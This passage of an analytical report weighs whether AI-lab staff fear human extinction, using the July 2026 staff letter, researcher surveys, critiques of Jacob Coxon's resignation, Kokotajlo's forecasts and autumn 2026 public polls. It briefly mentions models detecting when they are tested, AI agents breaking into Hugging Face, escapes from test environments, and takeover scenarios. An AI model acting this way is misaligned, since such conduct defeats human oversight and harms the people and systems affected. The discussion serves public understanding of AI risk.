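| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | About 10–20% | AI ends humanity |
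| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | None; "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible" | p(doom), not defined further |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2023 | None | AI could "cause grievous harm to the world" |

Only Musk's figure is plainly about extinction, and it has no date. Amodei's two outcomes may or may not include survivors. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* puts his estimate of things going "really, really badly" at 10–25%, which apparently combines the 2023 range with the 2025 wording. Hassabis declined to give a number because it would suggest more precision than anyone has, and Altman doesn't seem to have published one. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but none of these remarks expresses a belief that AI will probably kill everyone, or that it could do so by 2030.

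The heads of larger, more diversified technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, have mostly downplayed the danger. Concern among company leaders is therefore strongest at the specialised AI labs, whose founders often started them with this danger in mind.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the largest public expression of staff opinion. The statement expresses hope that AI will create a dramatically better future, but notes that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down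 alone, and the tools for pacing the whole frontier don't exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The text doesn't mention extinction, and The Decoder notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause either. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, but that society may need time to deal with cyberattacks or unemployment, could consistently sign it.

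News reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. A copy of the launch-day list preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so not every signatory builds AI. Hubinger, Nanda and Coxon also signed, so adding the letter's signatories to the people who gave individual warnings would count some people twice.

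The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough calculation of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening, with headcounts taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

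The DeepMind figure may be too high, since some of the Google signatories work elsewhere in the company. The other 96% weren't necessarily opposed, because many had probably not seen the letter within hours of its release, or don't sign petitions. At least 1,300 or so employees were willing to say that AI might outrun human control, and more may believe it.

Signing was also safer than it had been in 2024, when 13 current and former employees demanded a right to warn. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some people may have signed partly because their bosses had. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, apparently because they saw some risk in being identified.

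Seventy signatories added public comments, and their views vary widely. Michael Tontchev, who leads a safety evaluations team at Meta, compared facing a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." Nate Kratzer, a data scientist also at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good but took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good if done without proper care, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

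thezvi thought the letter's vagueness, which let all of them sign, was intentional, and he approved of it. Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is extreme, was less happy, complaining that "emerging risks" could refer either to AI models breaking out of their test environments today or to future machines that replace humanity. That ambiguity is also the best reason not to cite the letter as evidence that 1,300 people believe AI could cause extinction.

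### Safety teams and everyone else

Two small, older surveys show how worried people who work on AI risk can be. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI, and 44 replied. In one, he asked how likely it was that the future would be far less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. This outcome includes futures in which nobody dies, and Bensinger warned against drawing strong conclusions about the field from his results.

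In April 2023 Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, surveyed its staff, and 23 responded. Their median probability that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 70%. The Expert Survey used nearly the same question later that year, and the median among published AI researchers was 10%. Conjecture's staff had chosen to work for a company founded because of this danger, so their answers don't show what staff at OpenAI or Google believe.

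The latest results from AI Impacts' survey of published researchers are from December 2024 but were released only in September 2026, according to SMARTmania. About a tenth of the researchers contacted responded, 1,489 in all, and many of them don't work at a lab. They gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median for the general question was 5% in 2023, but this may not be a real doubling, because one version of the question already had a median of 10% that year.

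The gap between specialists and others matters because most of the insiders who speak publicly about extinction, including Hubinger, Marks, Nanda and Phuong, work on safety. Suppose that safety researchers make up 5% of a lab, and that 80% of them put the chance of extinction above 10%, while only 15% of their colleagues do. A journalist who interviewed the safety team would report that four in five are deeply worried, but only about 18% of the whole lab would put the chance that high.

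Concern extends beyond the safety teams. Coxon spent nearly all his time at the labs on pretraining. David Clyde, who does the same work at OpenAI, wrote under the July letter that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, was much milder. He wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". He supports being able to slow down, but we can't tell from his comment whether he fears extinction.

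### Staff who reject the claim

Some people who build AI think the danger is negligible. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and left to found his own AI company, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't really reason or plan, and that an intelligent machine would have no desire to dominate unless someone built it in. His view is a counterexample to the claim that everyone building AI is worried, and to Marks's rule about seniority if that rule applies outside Anthropic.

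After Coxon's thread, the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta or DeepMind and doubted that AI would cause mass death. Some replied only "Lol" or "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së*, an Albanian article on the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was exaggerated, given the lack of detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. This is a fair reply to claims that extinction is inevitable, but it doesn't rebut Hubinger's 10% estimate.

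Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety research company, objected to how the warning portrayed people in the industry. He said AI workers had not suddenly come to believe the week before that AI would kill everyone. He thought experts' views were far more nuanced, and he wanted attention on concrete problems such as users bypassing a model's safeguards. He attributed some of the mockery to people having discussed the idea for years. A colleague who laughs at Coxon may therefore be bored with the argument rather than convinced that it is wrong.

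Some of "the people building AI" work in China, but none of the named insiders who backed Coxon works at a Chinese lab, and neither the July letter nor Palisade's interviews covered one. One of Field's interviewees, a professor from China, said that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, or think it is years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". This is one person's impression from 2025, and opinion may have changed since.

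## How much a resignation proves

Coxon saw some of what he described and inferred the rest. Colleagues told him in private that they were afraid, so he could report their beliefs at first hand. He also told Axios that models "know when they're being tested", which he called a daily fact of the work. Other researchers can check this by reading the reasoning that models write out, and Anthropic had described the behaviour in a 2025 report on one of its own models. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so an insider who warns that one would kill people is making a forecast, though with more knowledge of the current technology than most people have.

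His thread mixed observations with predictions. Fortune quotes him as writing that "we have all witnessed the progress" in hacking and other fields. That progress is documented. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and AI went on to solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October. Fortune also quotes his prediction that AI systems would soon be able to "revolutionize any field overnight".

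Insiders are most useful on matters that companies keep secret, such as what an unreleased model can do, whether managers skipped a safety procedure, or what went wrong in a test. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic made it redact the most compelling evidence. An employee who has seen that evidence can judge better than an outsider how soon AI might start improving itself. The evidence would be much less help in judging whether the resulting system would turn on people, or whether anyone could stop it.

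### Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon compared

A warning deserves more weight if the speaker had access to relevant facts, lost something by speaking and has little to gain. It also deserves more weight if other people can check the details, the speaker's earlier predictions came true, and someone independent confirms the account. None of the three best-known people to leave a lab and warn about AI does well on all six criteria.

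| Test | Hinton | Kokotajlo | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Part-time at Google for ten years, until 2023 | Governance and forecasting at OpenAI, until 2024 | Three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, until 2026 |
| Cost | Low, since he was ready to retire | High, since he risked most of his family's wealth | Moderate: unvested shares and a career in AI |
| Incentives | None obvious | Runs a group known for its AI forecasts | Still owns OpenAI shares |
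| Checkable content | Little | A lot, with dates and numbers | Some |
| Past predictions | Mixed | Good on AI capabilities | No public record |
| Corroboration | Bengio shares his concern, LeCun rejects it | Documents confirmed OpenAI's exit terms | Colleagues confirmed the beliefs he described |

Giving something up when resigning is good evidence of sincerity, but people tend to make too much of it. It is a costly signal, an act that is hard to fake because it hurts. Kokotajlo sent the strongest one when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He kept his shares in the end, but the signal still counts because he couldn't have known that he would. Sincere people are often wrong, though, and a large sacrifice doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

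Hinton's greatest strength as a witness is that he changed his mind about how far off general AI was. His record as a forecaster is less impressive. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, but five years later hospitals still needed them. By his own account, he made the opposite mistake with general AI, placing it too far in the future. His 10% to 20% estimate is a personal judgement, with no published model for others to test.

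Coxon's access was the most recent, and he had worked at two rival labs. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects warnings from nine experts and says that his thread prompted people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. The nine may not have got their beliefs from him, but they spoke up in the same week in response to the same post, so their warnings shouldn't be counted as nine independent findings. Even Dario Amodei wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). This is strong support for what Coxon said about the builders' beliefs, but on the size of the risk, it adds another opinion from inside the same company.

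### Kokotajlo's forecasts against events

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that describes the next five years of AI, year by year. He went through it with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

| Forecast in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, training a model costs over $100 million and revenue covers it | Both came true |
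| In 2024, the US and China fight over chip restrictions | The US imposed them in 2022 |
| In 2024, the chip shortage eases | It got worse |
| By 2025, developers care less about size and more about letting models work for longer, in groups | Broadly right |
| AI agents emerge from models trained on games such as Diplomacy | Agents came, but from training on coding, mathematics and web research |
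| By 2026, AI propaganda helps split the internet into separate political worlds | Mostly didn't happen |
| In 2026, hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Over a billion people use AI |

Collier calls the essay "frighteningly accurate". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions, but its writer worked with him on his next scenario and so is not a neutral judge. Graders also have some room to be generous with a story, because they have to decide which sentences count as predictions. Kokotajlo admits that what he wrote about chip factories was too vague to show exactly how wrong he was. Even so, few people in 2021 foresaw the path from chatbots to models that reason in writing and then to teams of agents.

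His next scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and contains many more numbers. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming able to seize control from humanity. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By mid-2025, the best model scored 74.5% on a test of coding skill, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, raised the 65% estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

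An outside comparison also gives some reason to trust insiders on the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the AI Futures Project's scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months, though the pace he cites, 70% to 90% of the scenario's, is the project's own estimate. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it too. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months usually arrived in six to 18.

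In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's report, that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That would put progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It would also mean that their forecasting model had failed, because less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows development.

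Naam draws the opposite lesson from data released by OpenAI and Google. On real work inside those companies, AI succeeded 80% of the time only with tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of such tasks by more than a hundredfold. Part of the gap arises because the scenario measured tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The two findings may be compatible, because AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks.

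Kokotajlo's dates have also shifted back and forth. FutureSearch, whose forecasters studied the *AI 2027* models and expected slower progress, notes that he and his co-authors drifted towards its view during 2025, but that he and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026. In the first quarter of that year, his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He deserves credit for changing his mind in public, but anyone who plans around one of his dates should expect it to change.

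None of this tests his estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe. His correct predictions were mostly about what companies would build and how soon, while his clearest failure, on propaganda, was about how people would use it. A catastrophe depends on both, and on what goals the systems have. When Collier asked how far his record should make people trust *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", because it predicts more technological leaps than the earlier essay did. The forecasting tournament is another reason for caution, since participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

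### How far the news should move an estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how little a single resignation can prove. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the danger is high, meaning that AI companies on their present course will more likely than not cause human extinction, and a 95% chance that it is low. The 5% is your confidence in the high-danger view, not your p(doom), which is your overall probability that AI will cause human extinction.

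Now take a company with 2,300 staff. If the danger is low, each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning loudly over extinction in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 90% (1 − 0.999²³⁰⁰). If the danger is high, each person is twice as likely to resign, but the chance of at least one resignation rises only to 99%. When somebody does resign, your 5% becomes:

(0.05 × 0.99) ÷ (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.5%

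A loud resignation should barely change the estimate, because one could be expected at a company of that size whether or not the danger is high. Information the person reveals can matter much more. If Coxon had published an internal test result that was ten times as likely to exist in the high-danger case as in the other, the probability of high danger would rise from 5% to about 34%.

In theory, interviewing 20 randomly chosen staff would also be more informative than a thread with over 100 million views. If 60% of staff would be alarmed when the danger is high and 30% when it is low, finding 12 alarmed people among the 20 is about 47 times as likely when the danger is high ((0.6 ÷ 0.3)¹² × (0.4 ÷ 0.7)⁸). That result would raise the 5% probability of high danger to about 71%.

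The 71% figure is much too high, though, because the formula works only if the 20 people reached their views independently. Colleagues at a lab read the same essays and often have the same friends. If their views amount to only five independent opinions, three of them alarmed, the figure falls to about 12%.

Recruitment can weaken the evidence further. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, suspects that the labs' leaders and many of their staff have absorbed a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If labs hire people who already believe this, many of their staff will be alarmed however small the danger is. If 55% would be alarmed in the low-danger case, instead of 30%, the same 12 out of 20 raises the 5% only to about 5.5%, no more than the single resignation did.

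A belief that someone brought to the job may still be true, and people who worried about AI early may have joined the labs because they were right. But then the case for the belief depends on their arguments, and their job titles add little. We would learn more from knowing how many staff became more worried after they arrived, and how many became less worried. Hinton is a clear example of someone who became more worried. Coxon is a weaker one, because he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, but he did ignore a friend's plea to quit and only later became alarmed enough to leave.

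These corrections don't affect the claim that people who build AI are afraid of it. If 12 of 20 randomly chosen staff are alarmed, probably between about 40% and 80% of all staff are, wherever they got the idea.

### Was it marketing?

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* points out that Anthropic's share prospectus was due about three weeks after Coxon resigned. The Daily Wire suspected a stunt, reasoning that a product that could end the world must be powerful. But Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, and accusing OpenAI, whose shares he does own, of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to raise their price.

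Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues more generally that warnings like these would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they encourage politicians to hold hearings and propose pauses just when the labs need fast growth to justify their valuations. AI stocks did fall in the days after the thread, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, despite doubting the executives' motives. A company might still accept a bad week in return for rules that shut out its rivals, but since Coxon no longer works there, the evidence for that would have to come from the company's lobbying.

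Big Technology also notes that people who give warnings can benefit from them through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. This is a fair reason to be somewhat suspicious of anyone whose career now depends on the subject, but not to ignore the parts of their account that others can check.

The Daily Wire also alleges coordination, citing a researcher, Parker Thayer, who found that officers of three groups that favour restrictions on AI shared the thread within 15 minutes. A fund that advises Jaan Tallinn, a major investor in Anthropic, had recommended grants to all three groups or their affiliates. Coxon told Fox News that he hadn't coordinated with anyone. The speed proves little, because The Wall Street Journal had published its story shortly before he posted, and people who campaign on AI would have been watching. The common donor is a better point, but it undermines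 the independence of the endorsements, which should count for less than endorsements from three unconnected groups.

Coxon had worked at the two companies for three years, although the same article calls him an entry-level employee who had barely arrived. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, however, and had done almost no safety work, which limits what he could know about how well its safeguards function. His lack of safety work also makes his alarm slightly more informative, because people expect worry more from safety researchers than from someone whose job was to make models more capable.

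### No proof and no mechanism

Critics with very different politics complained that Coxon gave no details. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted screenshots, emails or an account of a time when managers ignored a warning. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and feared it would lead to "terrible policy", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon revealed nothing that wasn't already public.

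This is largely correct as a criticism of his evidence. He may have given so little partly because staff promise to keep company information secret, and he could have been taken to court for releasing the documents Forlini wanted. He could still have described in general terms what changed his mind, or said how likely he thought extinction was. Forlini herself sees one advantage in his vagueness, because other researchers may find it easier to speak if they don't have to prove a case.

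He also didn't explain how software would kill eight billion people. In the CNN report carried by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, points out that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, had to enter on a USB drive. Eric Xing adds that instructions for making chemical weapons are openly available online, but laws and controls on supplies keep such weapons rare.

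Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares thinks the details don't matter, because a system far more intelligent than people would find methods that nobody has imagined. He has a point, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. But in chess both the champion's skill and the rules are known, while Soares has to assume both an intelligence that doesn't exist yet and its ability to overcome every physical obstacle Xing describes. Xing calls this "handwaving" that might suit a casual conversation, and wants lawmakers to insist on a chain of physical evidence.

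### Could the claim ever be proved wrong?

Khlaaf's deeper objection is that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that unfalsifiable ones come to resemble religious arguments. If humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger can say that his estimate of over 10% left an almost 90% chance of survival. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within the decade a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and humanity survives. The odds that the first was the better forecaster should fall by only about a tenth (0.9 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.90).

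Estimates of the risk of nuclear war have the same weakness, and few people would ignore them for that reason. Forecasters can break the story into steps that people can observe, as *AI 2027* does. Larsen's claim that superintelligence is "going to happen" unless people act deliberately to stop it is also partly testable, because progress could stall without anyone intervening. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but because he said "could," he wouldn't be wrong if they weren't. A warning is more useful if it includes what evidence would make its author less worried, and most of the insiders' statements in September 2026 didn't include this.

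Big Technology goes further, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the insiders' percentages guesswork. The percentages are guesses, but so is the belief that the risk is too small to matter, and numbers at least show how far two people disagree.

### Present harms, and the people who stay

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction lets them avoid addressing the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms had been growing across party lines. Her argument is about where public attention should go, so it could be right even if the extinction risk is high. Present harms and extinction risk don't always compete for attention. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, harmed a company, and it is also the incident that people who fear a loss of control cite most often.

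Newport asks why people who believe their work could kill everyone don't stop doing it. He compares the labs to companies that admit to building a weapon of mass destruction and decline to stop. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of systems, AI agents that work for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety limits. He doesn't think these agents can become superintelligent, but he expects them to do serious damage. He says the labs could abandon them and lose almost no revenue. That last claim is doubtful, because the ability to work unsupervised for long periods also makes coding agents valuable.

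Many of those who stay say that a less responsible rival would move faster if they stopped. Samuel Marks gave this as one reason and commercial incentives as another, and wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", according to The Daily Wire. The argument about rivals is coherent, but it also suits people with large salaries and unvested shares, and every lab can make it about the others. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

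If Newport is right, staff who stay are acting badly, but that doesn't make AI any less dangerous. Staying could still be evidence that they don't mean what they say, since most people who truly expected their work to kill their families would leave. The evidence is weak, because someone who puts the chance at 10% and thinks a careful lab can lower it might honestly decide to stay. This reason for doubting staff doesn't apply to Coxon, who stopped doing the work.

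## What the public thinks, and what moves it

Long before Coxon resigned, most Americans thought AI might threaten humanity. In May 2023, 61% believed it could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Two months later, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that three in four of both Democrats and Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Similar headlines in September 2026 therefore don't show that the insiders' warnings persuaded anyone.

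### The polls of autumn 2026

Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's thread. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. Politico combined the three groups and reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams went further with its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but respondents had rated a risk, and someone who sees a moderate risk may not be afraid.

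YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* adds that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.

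Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the highest figure for concern about extinction. Its headline figure of 73% combines the 38% of adults who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

The most carefully sampled poll came later, from 9 to 13 October, when Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post using a panel recruited by random sampling. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. A similar share, 27%, called human extinction from AI likely in a poll of 3,008 registered voters the summer before, between 29 May and 3 June, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity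 and don't care*.

| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September | 63% |
| At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September | 37% |
| High risk of human extinction due to AI | ABC/Post, October | 33% |
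| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June | 27% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, September | 17% |

Most of the spread, from 17% to 73%, comes from how the questions were worded. Samples of this size have a margin of error of two or three points, so chance can't explain a range that wide.

### "Concerned", "moderate risk" and 5%

Concern depends on both how likely an outcome seems and how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be "very concerned" because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 30% may be "not so concerned" because they are resigned to it or it feels remote. Quinnipiac also asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which includes systems that are unlikely to end it.

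Questions about the level of risk come closer to measuring a probability, but respondents still answer in words. The median respondent to Politico's poll chose "moderate risk", since 37% chose something stronger and 63% chose that or stronger. The public's median probability therefore depends on what that respondent means by "moderate". If it means 5%, the public's estimate matches that of the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey, but if it means 30%, the public's estimate is six times as high.

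People who answer "moderate risk" may well have a small probability in mind. When Karger's team asked members of the public for a percentage in the tournament project, their median was 2%. That was a few years earlier and with a different sample, but the same person could answer "2%" in one survey and "moderate risk" in another.

People also use "likely" loosely. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said the same of an act of God, and 25% said it of an alien invasion. Some of the people who called an alien invasion "somewhat likely" probably didn't mean a chance anywhere near 50%.

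It is also a mistake to compare the 63% with an expert's 5%, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. The nearest equivalent among researchers is the 47% who gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a chance of 10% or more in 2023. Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers typed numbers and were considering a wider outcome. To compare the groups properly, a pollster would have to ask the public the researchers' question and collect percentages.

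### Slower, paused or stopped

Answers about policy vary with the choices offered. In a late-September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Someone can think AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular remedy.

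Politico gave respondents two options, and 48% favored pausing the development of more advanced models while 31% favored continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Campaigners could report the Quinnipiac result as 77% wanting AI slowed or stopped, and opponents as only 30% wanting a halt. CBS found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely.

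The highest figure for public support of a pause comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. It reports that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". The group's interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but that wording makes a pause easier to support, since few people want to back AI that hasn't been proven safe.

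Most Americans in CBS's poll also said the US needed to develop AI to be competitive, and had to do so faster than China. Yet in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the world, while 23% put staying ahead first. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found almost the same split among voters in December 2025, when eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress. Most people choose safety when pollsters make them choose, but otherwise they want both, and a law that slowed American companies might not allow that.

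### Jobs, electricity and misuse come first

In the ABC/Post poll, extinction came last among the risks that people rated:

| Due to the growth of AI | Share who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

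This order reflects how likely people think each outcome is, and a well-informed person might give the same order, because AI has already hacked secure systems. It doesn't show which outcome people most want the government to prevent. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

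In a Quinnipiac poll that asked directly about misuse, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Some people fear extinction through misuse, such as a terrorist engineering a virus with AI's help, so the 33% doesn't measure how many worry about extinction. But the loss-of-control scenario that Coxon and Hubinger describe is clearly not the public's main worry about AI.

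When voters have to choose, they also lean towards economic worries over loss of control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Electricity bills strongly affect local support for data centres. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. More people in that poll worried about electricity costs than about job losses.

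People are more likely to name nuclear war than AI as a cause of human extinction. When YouGov asked 1,128 citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes, the top answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%), according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Jain found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but most of them did not name AI as one of their two top issues. Those who left it off made up a quarter of all voters, so only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI. That is roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who named AI. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is one explanation. They may also think that extinction is far off or that no politician can prevent it, or they may have ticked "likely" without much thought. Under any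 of these explanations, a candidate shouldn't expect 27% of the electorate to vote on the issue.

### Outside the United States

Public First also asked its questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, says that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and support for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%. Some respondents may have been reacting to the reasons included in the options, since the pause option said that AI is already advanced enough and the option to continue mentioned large benefits for humanity.

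Seventeen percent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the most extreme answer available. The average across the six countries was 12%, so the other five must average about 11%.

Opinium polled British adults for the radio station LBC later in September. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether. Before the warnings, in a December poll of 1,287 British adults, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. That is close to Quinnipiac's American figure for a similarly loose question.

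### Did the September warnings change opinion?

The warnings reached people, with 69% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saying they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Very few pollsters have asked the same question before and after the news, which they would need to do to find out whether it changed anyone's mind.

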